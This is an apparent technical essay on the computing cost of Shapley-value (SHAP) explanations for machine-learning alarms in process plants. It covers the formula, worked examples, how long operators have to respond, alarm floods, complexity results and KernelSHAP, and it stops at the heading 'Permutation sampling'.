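# The cost of Shapley-value explanations in real-time monitoring, and when to use faster explainers

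## What a Shapley-value explanation of an alarm is

A Shapley-value explanation of an alarm is a list of numbers, one per sensor, that divides a machine-learning model's output among its input readings. The division rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s to share a joint gain among the players who produced it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) gathered several earlier uses of the rule in machine learning under the name SHAP, which now refers to both a family of methods and a popular software library.

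Suppose a water treatment plant has a few dozen sensors on its tanks, pumps and valves. A monitoring model turns sensor readings into an anomaly score or a fault class. In this plant it returns an anomaly score, a single number that rises as the readings depart from normal operation. When the score crosses a threshold chosen by the engineers, an alarm goes off. The operator then knows that something is unusual, but not where. In *ShaTS*, Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó (2025) say that such models detect deviations well but work as black boxes, which is a significant drawback in industry because staff struggle to find the root cause in time to act on it.

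Readings that are each normal can be alarming in combination. A valve that reads "closed" is normal, and so is a high flow in the pipe behind it, but the two together are alarming. Effects that depend on two or more features together are called interactions, and a good monitoring model picks up many of them. The operator therefore often can't explain an alarm by finding the reading furthest from its usual value, and needs numbers that come from the model itself. These numbers are called attributions. Each one measures how much one sensor or feature contributed to one output of the model, and is positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it. An explainer is a procedure that produces attributions.

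Some explainers exploit the internal structure of one type of model, such as decision trees. Others are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs. *AcME* (Dandolo, Masiero and colleagues, 2021) makes a practical case for model-agnostic explainers. Users of decision-support systems often have no background in machine learning, and they can keep reading the same sort of list when engineers replace the model.

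### The Shapley formula

In Shapley's setting there are $n$ players, and a coalition is any subset of them. A function $v$ gives the worth $v(S)$ of every coalition $S$. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players and $|S|$ is the number of players in $S$. The sum runs over every coalition that leaves $i$ out, including the empty one. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the coalition's worth with $i$ minus its worth without $i$.

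The fraction is a weight, which Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, interpret as $1/n$ divided by the number of ways to choose $|S|$ players from the other $n-1$. Each coalition size therefore has the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With three players, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two single-player coalitions has 1/6, and the two-player coalition has 1/3.

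Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gives a version that is easier to picture. The players join one at a time in a random order, with every order equally likely, and a player's value is the average amount that the player adds on joining. The weight in the formula is the fraction of all orders in which the members of $S$, and nobody else, come before $i$.

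### How SHAP turns a model into a game

SHAP applies the rule to an alarm by treating the features as players and the model's output as the gain. The value $v(S)$ is then the model's score when only the features in $S$ are present, but most models cannot run on an incomplete row.

The usual way round this is to fill the gaps from background data: stored rows, usually from the training data, that supply replacement values. Features in the coalition keep the values they had at the alarm. The other features take their values from a background row. The model scores the completed row, the explainer repeats this for each background row, and the average of the scores is the worth of the coalition:

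$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\; b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds the alarm values of the features in the coalition, and $b^{(k)}_{\bar S}$ holds the values of all the other features in the $k$-th of $m$ background rows. Dandolo and colleagues give an example of a filled row using data about people. The observed person is a man aged 24 who weighs 88 kg and is 185 cm tall. If only age is in the coalition, the row passed to the model might describe a woman aged 24 who weighs 60 kg and is 193 cm tall.

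The value $v(N)$ of the coalition with every feature present is the score that set off the alarm, and the value $v(\varnothing)$ of the empty coalition is the average score over the background data, often called the baseline or base value.

Lundberg and Lee instead define SHAP with a conditional expectation, which is the average output among cases in which the coalition's features have the observed values. This keeps the missing features consistent with the known ones. They treat filling in the missing features from background data, independently of the known ones, as an approximation, because conditional distributions are hard to estimate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the better definition. They take a model with two binary inputs that returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and data in which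 the two inputs are always equal. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the second input an attribution of 1/4, although the model ignores it, while filling from background data gives it zero.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on what the user wants to know. In one experiment they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that, like background filling, breaks the link between present and absent features. This experiment tests how well the attributions describe the model, and by that standard background filling suits an operator who asks why the score went up. The drawback is that some of the filled rows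 describe states the plant could never be in, such as a closed valve with full flow behind it, and the model still has to score them.

### The four axioms

Shapley's rule owes much of its standing to a uniqueness result. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The attributions add up to the full amount to be shared, which for SHAP is the output at the alarm minus the average output over the background data.
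- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- **Null player** (also called dummy). A feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If a model's output is the sum of two models' outputs, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

Lists differ in how they count. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, gives Shapley's original three, in which the efficiency condition also covers null players.

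Efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, matters most in a control room. Say the score averages 0.1 on the background data and reaches 0.9 at the alarm. The attributions then sum to the difference, 0.8. If two sensors have 0.45 and 0.25, everything else contributes a net 0.10, and the operator knows to check those two first. Without efficiency, the attributions would still give a ranking, but the operator couldn't tell whether the top two sensors explained most of the alarm or a small part of it. The net 0.10 can include large positive and negative attributions that cancel.

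The axioms determine how to divide the worth once $v$ is fixed, but not which $v$ to use. For instance, *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) introduces a $v$ designed specifically for anomaly scores. It fills in absent features with the values that make the anomaly score as low as possible, rather than with values from stored rows. The result is also a Shapley value and satisfies the same axioms, but its numbers can differ from SHAP's.

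### A worked example

Take a model with three sensors and the score $2a + 4bc$. Sensor $a$ acts alone, while $b$ and $c$ matter only together. The background data is one row with all three sensors at zero, and at the alarm all three read 1. There are eight coalitions:

| Sensors kept at their alarm values | Row the model scores $(a, b, c)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
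| b | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| a, b | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| a, c | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| b, c | (0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| a, b, c | (1, 1, 1) | 6 |

Adding $a$ raises the score by 2 whichever sensors are already there, so its attribution is 2. For $b$ the formula has four terms. Joining the empty coalition adds 0, and so does joining $a$. Joining $c$ adds 4, and joining $a$ and $c$ together also adds 4. With the weights from above,

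$$\phi_b = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 = 2$$

Sensor $c$ plays the same role as $b$ and also gets 2. The three attributions sum to 6, which is the alarm score minus the baseline of 0.

Averaging over joining orders gives the same answer faster. $b$ arrives after $c$ in half of all orders and adds 4 each time, for an average of 2. Shapley's paper describes a market that works the same way, where a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one trader owns a left glove and another owns a right glove, each trader's value is 50 cents.

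An operator who sees 2, 2 and 2 cannot tell that $b$ and $c$ interact, because the model $2a + 2b + 2c$ would produce the same attributions. Yet in the original model, returning $b$ alone to zero lowers the score from 6 to 2, a drop of twice its attribution.

Shapley values also depend on the background data. Add a second background row in which $b$ is 1 and the other two sensors are zero. The baseline is still 0 and the alarm score is still 6, but keeping $c$ alone now gives an average score of 2, because $b$ is already 1 in one of the two rows. Recomputing over the eight coalitions gives 2 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 3 for $c$. Sensors $b$ and $c$ no longer get equal credit, even though they enter the model in identical ways. Some researchers regard this as a breach of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues disagree because a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.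 Their reading is sensible for an alarm, since $b = 1$ was common in normal operation and $c = 1$ was not.

Three sensors give eight coalitions, and each extra sensor doubles the number. A more realistic reference case for estimating computing time is a plant with 52 sensors, 100 background rows, and a monitoring model that takes 10 microseconds per model row (one input row passed through the model) when it processes rows in batches.

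### Explaining the model and finding the physical cause

Everything so far concerns the model. Janzing and colleagues state that the inputs cause the output in the sense that a computer calculates the output from them, and that this carries no information about what causes what outside the computer.

For example, a worn pump in a plant delivers less water, so the level in the next tank falls and the pressure further downstream drops. If the pressure reading was the most informative one in training, the model may rely heavily on it, and the pressure sensor will then top the list of attributions. That list correctly explains the score, but the sensor is working properly, and replacing it would not fix the pump.

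The SHAP library's documentation warns about this. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so that they knew the true effect of every feature. Advertising had no effect on renewal, but it was correlated with heavy product use and recent upgrades, which did affect it. The trained model used advertising as a proxy for them, so SHAP gave it a positive effect. SHAP also gave bug reporting a positive effect, although it had none, because the customers who most needed the product reported more bugs.

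Conditional expectations, the other way to define $v$, may help a little when the question is about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that keeps only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking genes by the conditional version recovered more of the 40 than background filling did. The conditional version spreads credit over features that carry similar information, which is more useful for listing candidates than for identifying one broken pump. Correlated sensors can also mislead a Shapley-based test. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) simulated two dependent sensors and found cases where the test flagged the healthy one almost every time once the anomaly at the other grew large.

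Takeishi and Kawahara note that rigorously localising an anomaly requires a causal model of the system, and that people solve the relaxed problem of attributing the anomaly score to the inputs because they lack such a model. Shapley values can address the harder problem when engineers have a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. In *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019) score each variable by how unexpected its value is given the values of its direct causes, then use Shapley values to divide responsibility for an outlier among the variables upstream of it. In the pump example, the low pressure is expected given the low flow, so it scores as unremarkable. The flow is too low for the pump's speed, so the method attributes the anomaly to the flow.

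*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) presents SIREN, a more recent method of this kind. SIREN follows a path from the outlier back towards normal data and adds up contributions along the way. It keeps efficiency, the null-player condition and linearity, but replaces symmetry with an asymmetry condition derived from the causal structure, since a cause and its effect should not share blame equally. It was more accurate and faster than earlier methods on synthetic graphs and on data from cloud services and supply chains. An ordinary SHAP explanation does not use causal structure, so someone who knows how the plant is connected has to trace the top-ranked sensor to the failed component.

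## Setting the time limit for an explanation

The time limit for an explanation is the longest delay after an alarm at which the explanation is still useful. Papers on explainers often say "real-time" instead, which has no fixed meaning. *Enabling Efficient and Flexible Interpretability of Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes* (Zaccaria, Masiero and colleagues, 2024) calls KernelSHAP, the standard model-agnostic SHAP method, incompatible with decision support when one explanation takes 124 seconds or more, but gives no time limit. Its data come from a simulated chemical plant that records a sample every three minutes, so a 124-second explanation would be ready before the next sample. Whether that is soon enough depends on how quickly the fault develops and what the operator has to do about it.

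### Four intervals

It is easy to use one of these intervals where another belongs:

- The sampling interval is the time between successive readings.
- The time to detection runs from the start of the fault to the alarm. Confusingly, EEMUA's *Alarm Response Time*, a definition from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, gives that name to this interval, which ends before the operator has done anything.
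- The operator's available time runs from the alarm to the last moment at which action can still prevent the consequence.
- The time to automatic action runs from the alarm to the point at which a safety system shuts the equipment down by itself. Engineers call this shutdown a trip.

Detection can be slow even when the sampling interval is short. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Fault Classification in the Tennessee Eastman Process*, by Avanashilingam and Velayudhan, trains a fault classifier on data from the same simulated plant, divided into windows of 60 samples that overlap by 10. With three minutes between samples, each window lasts three hours and a new one ends every two and a half hours. If a live system ran on that schedule, a fault could occur two and a half hours before the next window ended, and saving a minute on the explanation would make little difference.

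### Working out the operator's time

Safety engineers already calculate most of the necessary figures. Their starting point is the process safety time, which the standard IEC 61511 defines as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start the clock at the alarm instead and estimate

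$$\text{process safety time} = \frac{PV_{\text{haz}} - PV_{\text{sp}}}{\text{rate of change}}$$

Here $PV_{\text{sp}}$ is the value of the process variable at which the alarm goes off, and $PV_{\text{haz}}$ is its value at the hazardous event. The two definitions differ by the time to detection, so anyone who takes a process safety time from a plant's documents should check which starting point it uses.

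One of their cases is a compressor whose gas normally leaves at 62°C. The alarm is at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C, a difference of 40°C. If a cooling failure raised the temperature by 2°C a minute, a rate assumed here for easy arithmetic, the process safety time would be 40/2 = 20 minutes. Real rates change as an upset develops, so Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates against a dynamic simulation of the plant. An anomaly score has no design limit to extrapolate to, so for a machine-learning alarm, engineers can replay simulated or past faults through the monitoring model and measure the time between the alarm and the consequence.

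Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, recommends allowing at most half the process safety time for the operator's response. The allowed time has to cover diagnosis, corrective action and getting out of harm's way. He recommends more than 5 minutes when the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 minutes when someone has to troubleshoot in the plant. In the compressor example, the allowed time is 10 minutes, which is enough for a response from the control room but just short of enough for one in the plant.

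The time limit for the explanation is the total time available after the alarm minus the time needed for the later steps. Suppose drills show that operators need 3 minutes to trace the cause from the top-ranked sensors and choose an action, and 4 minutes to carry it out and check the result. The explanation then has to arrive within 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 minutes of the alarm. The time an operator takes to notice the alarm does not reduce this limit if it is under 3 minutes, because the explainer runs in the meantime. In the reference case, at 10 microseconds per row, the model can evaluate 18 million rows in 3 minutes.

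This result is sensitive to its inputs. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides the process safety time into the time to trip and the time available for the automatic safety function. Operators usually want to prevent the trip as well as the accident, because a trip stops production. If the compressor tripped at 110°C, they would have 15 minutes instead of 20. Half of that is 7.5 minutes, and subtracting the same 7 minutes leaves 30 seconds for the explanation.

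An earlier alarm can gain more time than a faster explainer. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from HSE, the UK safety regulator, includes the principle that alarm levels should leave operators enough time to respond before the condition escalates. Moving the compressor alarm from 80°C to 70°C would add 5 minutes to the process safety time but cause more false alarms. Lowering the threshold on an anomaly score has the same drawback.

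Operators also diagnose faults without help. If an experienced operator would find the cause on the trend displays in 90 seconds, an explanation that takes 3 minutes can only confirm it. The practical limit is the shorter of the two times.

Some faults leave the operator too little time to respond to an alarm, even with a faster explainer. Akintoye and Harrow studied three scenarios in a para-xylene plant: high compressor temperature, high column pressure and low liquid level. All three left the operator far less than the 20 to 30 minutes that the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used alarm guide, recommends as a minimum for safety alarms. (The real compressor heated up faster than the one in the example above.) They concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective layer of protection in these cases.

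### How reliable the response times are

Published figures for operators' response times range from Bridges's 5 minutes to EEMUA's 30. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives an expected time of 10 minutes for an operator to deal with an average alarm, including the time to see the process recover. The range is wide partly because EEMUA's figure is for safety alarms only.

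Such guidance rests mostly on professional experience. VanCamp (2016), a member of the committee for the American alarm standard ISA-18.2, writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the performance targets in the main standards are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them, and that validating them needs more research on human factors. A plant is better off using its own measurements. Bridges suggests practising each critical response until the chance of failing to finish in time is below 0.1, which may take one drill per operator per alarm per year. Those drills would also supply measured values for the 3 and 4 minutes in the calculation above. The 2007 figure is worth checking against the fourth edition of the guide, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), which has a section on operator response times.

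The studies by Zaccaria et al. and Franco de la Peña et al. timed computers and did not test operators, so they don't show whether faster explanations lead to better decisions. A direct test would give operators the same simulated faults, vary the delay before the explanation arrives, and compare how often they choose the right action in time.

### Automatic responses and later diagnosis

The calculation above applies when the explanation advises a person. If software acts on the explanation, the control loop sets the limit, which can be thousands of times shorter. Basaran and Dressler's *XAInomaly* describes such a case in Open RAN, an architecture for mobile networks, where one class of control loop repeats every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. An explainer helps to calculate a confidence score for each detected anomaly, and other network software uses the score. The paper reports a runtime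 of 33.6 seconds for its own explainer and 320 seconds for KernelSHAP, but doesn't state how many explanations a run covers. If a run covers all 10,000 samples in the data set, the paper's explainer takes about 3 milliseconds per sample, which is fast enough for the loop. If a run covers only one sample, the explainer takes more than 30 times the loop's 1-second maximum.

An automatic trip in a process plant runs on its own sensors and logic, so it happens whether or not an explanation is ready. Before the trip, an explanation can help an operator prevent it. After the trip, an explanation can help find the cause, and the time limit becomes the point at which someone has to decide whether to restart.

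In some plant safety functions, a person also acts in place of an automatic system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* includes the sensors, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that connects them in such a function, which needs more documentation, training and testing than an ordinary alarm. If operators needed an explainer to respond, it would arguably be part of the function too. It is safer to design the response so that it works even if the explanation never arrives.

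Explanations used for later diagnosis have the longest time limit. The alarm definition in ISA-18.2, which ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats, covers only conditions "requiring a timely response". Slow wear in a bearing may not qualify as an alarm, and its explanation only needs to be ready for the next maintenance meeting.

### Time limits in five settings

The sampling interval is a poor guide to the time limit, as these five settings show:

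| Setting | Interval | What sets the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT, a water treatment testbed | 1 second between readings | The operator's available time |
| Tennessee Eastman, a simulated chemical plant | 3 minutes between samples | The operator's available time |
| PIADE, data from packaging machines | 1-hour windows | The repair or maintenance decision |
| Vibration record of 2,000 points at 10 kHz | 0.2 seconds per record | How fast the machine is failing |
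| Open RAN control loop | 10 milliseconds to 1 second per cycle | The loop, if software uses the explanation |

Franco de la Peña and colleagues set their limit at SWaT's sampling interval of one second and treat any explainer that takes longer per window as unsuitable for real-time use. That limit is right for a system that explains a new window every second, but much stricter than necessary for an operator who has several minutes and needs one explanation per incident.

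With PIADE, Zaccaria and colleagues explain anomalies in data aggregated over an hour. A machine that starts to malfunction at the beginning of a window may run for nearly an hour before the model has a complete row to score, so a minute of computing adds little to the delay. A system that explained every vibration record from a continuous signal would have to finish five explanations a second, even though the damage may take weeks to develop. It makes more sense to score every record and explain one only when the score changes.

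### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time from an alarm to its explanation, and throughput is the number of explanations a system finishes in a given time. A system can meet the requirement for one but not the other.

Suppose 20 alarms arrive every minute, and each worker process computes one explanation at a time. If an explanation takes 3 seconds, the alarms require 60 seconds of computation per minute, which fully occupies one worker. If it takes 62 seconds, they require 1,240 seconds per minute, which takes 21 workers (1,240/60 ≈ 20.7). Zaccaria and colleagues measured roughly these times for AcME-AD, a perturbation explainer, and KernelSHAP, respectively. The 21 workers keep up with the alarms, but every operator still waits at least 62 seconds for an explanation. To shorten the wait, engineers have to split each explanation across several workers or run the model on fewer rows.

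A fully occupied worker is also too busy, because alarms do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive independently at random and every explanation takes $s$ seconds, the average wait before a single worker starts on an alarm is

$$W = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1-\rho)}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of the time that the worker is busy. With 3-second explanations, the wait is 1.5 seconds at $\rho = 0.5$ and 13.5 seconds at $\rho = 0.9$. As $\rho$ approaches 1 it grows without limit. Real alarms are worse than random ones, since a single upset often sets off many.

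### Alarm floods

In normal operation, throughput is rarely a problem. The target in the IChemE Safety Centre's guide is about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. At that rate, even an explainer that takes 62 seconds per alarm keeps one worker process busy only about 10% of the time.

Under the same guide, an alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. VanCamp describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, with 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time. Floods therefore took up about 9% of the time but produced about 57% of the alarms. An explainer at that plant would have had to produce more than half of its explanations under heavy load, and a test at the average alarm rate would not show how it performs under that load.

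The rate of 20 alarms a minute in the earlier calculation is extreme but realistic. VanCamp reports that poorly performing alarm systems commonly reach peaks of more than 250 alarms in ten minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery. One worker explaining those alarms in order at 3 seconds each would have taken almost 14 minutes, so the last explanations would have come after the explosion. At 62 seconds each, it would have taken more than four and a half hours.

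The mean explanation time can be well within the limit even when some explanations are late. If 95 explanations take 3 seconds each and 5 take 2 minutes each, the mean is about 9 seconds, but five explanations miss a 1-minute limit. Those five are likely to be late together, during the upset in which the operator most needs them. A better requirement is that, say, 99% of explanations arrive within the limit when engineers replay the worst alarm flood on record.

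It may be possible to meet that requirement with fewer explanations rather than more computers. In VanCamp's example of redundant alarms, a pump shuts down and sets off separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure. A single explanation may be enough for all three. The system can also drop any request whose time limit has passed, so that explanations nobody can use do not delay the others.

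## Counting the cost of exact and sampled Shapley values

A Shapley explainer spends most of its time running the monitoring model, so the easiest way to measure the computation for an explanation is to count the rows the model evaluates. In the reference case (52 sensors, 100 background rows and 10 microseconds per row), the model can evaluate 18 million rows within the 3-minute limit from the compressor example and 3 million within the 30-second limit.

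### Exact computation

Every coalition has a weight above zero in Shapley's formula. If an explainer skips one coalition and knows nothing about the model's internals, the missing worth could be any number, and so could the attributions that depend on it. An exact calculation for an arbitrary black box therefore needs all $2^M$ coalition values, where $M$ is the number of features. Each value takes one model row per background row, so

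$$\text{exact time} = 2^M \times m \times t$$

where $m$ is the number of background rows and $t$ is the time per model row. In the reference case that is about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ coalitions and $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ model rows, which would take roughly 143,000 years.

Better hardware helps very little. A million processors working in parallel would still need 52 days, and a model that ran 1,000 times faster would allow only ten more sensors. An exact calculation can handle 17 features within the 3-minute limit (taking 131 seconds) and 14 within 30 seconds. Software has similar limits. The R package kernelshap, documented in *Kernel SHAP*, computes exact values by default for up to 8 features. Its exact permutation method accepted up to 14 when its developers introduced it in *Permutation SHAP versus Kernel SHAP*, on Michael's and Christian's Blog.

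Exact Shapley values require only the $2^M$ coalition values, even though 52 sensors can join in a much larger number of orders, about $8 \times 10^{67}$. Many orders share the same marginal contributions, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that grouping them by which features come before a given one reduces the calculation to those $2^M$ values.

Most of these coalitions matter very little individually. With 52 sensors, the smallest weight in the formula is about $8 \times 10^{-17}$. If the anomaly score lies between 0 and 1, an error in the score of a coalition with that weight changes an attribution by less than $10^{-16}$. A good estimate can leave out nearly all of the coalitions, although an exact calculation needs every one.

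### Which models have a shortcut

The argument above applies to explainers that use only a model's inputs and outputs. An explainer that also uses the model's internals may need less computation. For a linear model with background filling, a sensor's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its alarm reading and its average background reading, which takes one subtraction and one multiplication. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists other models whose structure allows efficient exact algorithms, including decision trees, Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks.

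Complexity theorists have studied which models have such shortcuts. They call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers can be checked efficiently. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a certain kind of logical formula true. #P is the class of corresponding counting problems, such as counting the assignments that make the formula true. A problem is NP-hard or #P-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

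Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that when features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. Because of the efficiency property, the average can be calculated from the output and all the attributions. They also showed how to recover the attributions from the model's averages under several altered distributions.

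The average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, but it is #P-hard for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Explaining the weighted sum instead of the probability is easy because the problem is then linear.

In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) found that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", which resemble hand-written alarm logic. Under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate every attribution for such rules to within a chosen percentage of its true value, or always tell which of two features has the larger attribution. Sampling can still be useful, because a sampled attribution might be within 0.01 of the true value. That is accurate enough for a sensor whose attribution is 0.45,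 though for a sensor at 0.0001 the error could be 100 times the attribution itself.

Both papers define absent features through a probability distribution, whereas SHAP software usually averages over stored rows. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, mapped which combinations of model, distribution and SHAP variant are tractable. For distributions built from stored data, the main results are:

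| Model | Background filling | Conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that output a number | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Tree ensembles that output a class by vote | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks | No polynomial-time algorithm, under standard assumptions | NP-hard when features are independent |

The hardness results for background filling hold even with a single background row. For voting trees, Marzouk and colleagues prove this by turning any 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses that must all be true, into an ensemble with one tree per clause. Each of these trees votes "yes" if its clause is true and an extra on/off sensor is on. For $c$ clauses, another $c-1$ trees always vote "no", so a majority requires a "yes" from every clause tree.

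Every sensor is 1 in the row to be explained and 0 in the background row. Each coalition of the original sensors corresponds to one assignment of true and false. Adding the extra sensor to a coalition changes the output only if that assignment makes the formula true. Since every coalition has positive weight, the extra sensor's attribution is positive exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast exact explainer for voting trees could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

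Engineers therefore have a reason to explain a tree ensemble's numerical score instead of its final vote. Switching to another way of averaging marginal contributions is less promising. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) extends the link between Shapley values and average outputs to a family of indices that includes the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight.

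### What the hardness results leave open

Hardness results describe the worst case in a class of models as the models grow, so they do not show that a particular network with 52 inputs is hard to explain. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), for instance, proves that exact SHAP is tractable for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, if their width and sparsity stay fixed.

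The method in *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes exact Shapley values for neural networks and can stop early. It starts with all coalitions in one group and calculates lower and upper bounds on a feature's marginal contribution within the group. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the group into coalitions with and without some other feature, then repeats the calculation. For a linear model, the bounds are equal at the first step. The method handled search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods could, but its worst-case running time is still exponential, and it requires access to the network's weights.

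The results also depend on unproved assumptions, such as that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from NP. That question was still open in November 2026, when Lance Fortnow wrote *Another Step Towards Optiland* for Computational Complexity.

Even under those assumptions, hardness rules out polynomial time but does not prove that exponential time is necessary. To argue that it is, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for $n$ variables and some fixed $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm can also count a formula's solutions. Its running time is roughly 2 raised to a multiple of $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, an exponent that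 grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports a similar result, also covering counting, that an internal Claude model found independently.

Arguments that use this hypothesis to show that exact SHAP takes exponential time no longer work. Exact SHAP may still take exponential time, since, as Fortnow points out, the failure of a hypothesis does not make its consequences false. The new algorithms also do not make explanations faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

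The count of $2^M$ coalition values for a black box doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. It follows from the lack of information about the model, so the refutation doesn't change the figure of 143,000 years.

### KernelSHAP step by step

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a simple additive model to a sample of coalitions. For one alarm, it works as follows:

1. Choose $K$ coalitions.
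2. Calculate the worth $v(S)$ of each one by background filling.
3. Give each coalition a weight $\pi(S)$.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which sensors are present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The regression minimises

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where $\phi_0$ is the baseline. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so an implementation treats them as constraints. The baseline must equal $v(\varnothing)$, and the attributions must add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. This guarantees efficiency for any sample of coalitions.

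The earlier three-sensor model, with score $2a + 4bc$, shows how a linear fit can recover Shapley values even though the model is not linear. With $M = 3$, the six remaining coalitions all have weight 1/3, so the weights do not affect the answer. The attributions must add up to 6. Substituting this constraint into the squared errors leaves

$$2(\phi_a - 2)^2 + \phi_b^2 + (\phi_b - 4)^2 + \phi_c^2 + (\phi_c - 4)^2$$

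The minimum is at coefficients of 2, 2 and 2, which are the exact Shapley values, even though the additive model fits several coalitions poorly because it cannot represent the interaction between $b$ and $c$.

Leaving out a coalition changes the attributions. Without the coalition of $a$ and $b$, the last term disappears, and the best fit under the same constraint is 2.5 for $a$, 2.5 for $b$ and 1 for $c$. These still add up to 6, so a correct total is not evidence that the sample was large enough.

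With 52 sensors, the weights are very uneven. The 104 coalitions with exactly one sensor present or one missing account for about 23% of the total weight, while the roughly $5 \times 10^{14}$ coalitions of 26 sensors account for less than 1%. It therefore makes sense to evaluate all 104 and sample from the rest.

Implementations choose coalitions in different ways. Dandolo and colleagues describe a version that takes those with the highest weights. In *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, Aanes (2026) says the classical version typically draws coalitions with replacement and is more likely to draw those with higher weights. If the probabilities are proportional to $\pi$, around 490 of 2,152 draws would fall on the same 104 coalitions. Aanes proposes drawing without replacement, but this performed about as well as an improved existing method that allows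 repeats. The R package kernelshap uses exact calculation for some coalitions and sampling for the others.

Many samplers also pair each coalition they draw with its complement. Each pair requires two coalition evaluations, so a fair comparison has to count both. *Adalina* (2026) counts both and derives a condition for when pairing reduces the error.

### Permutation sampling

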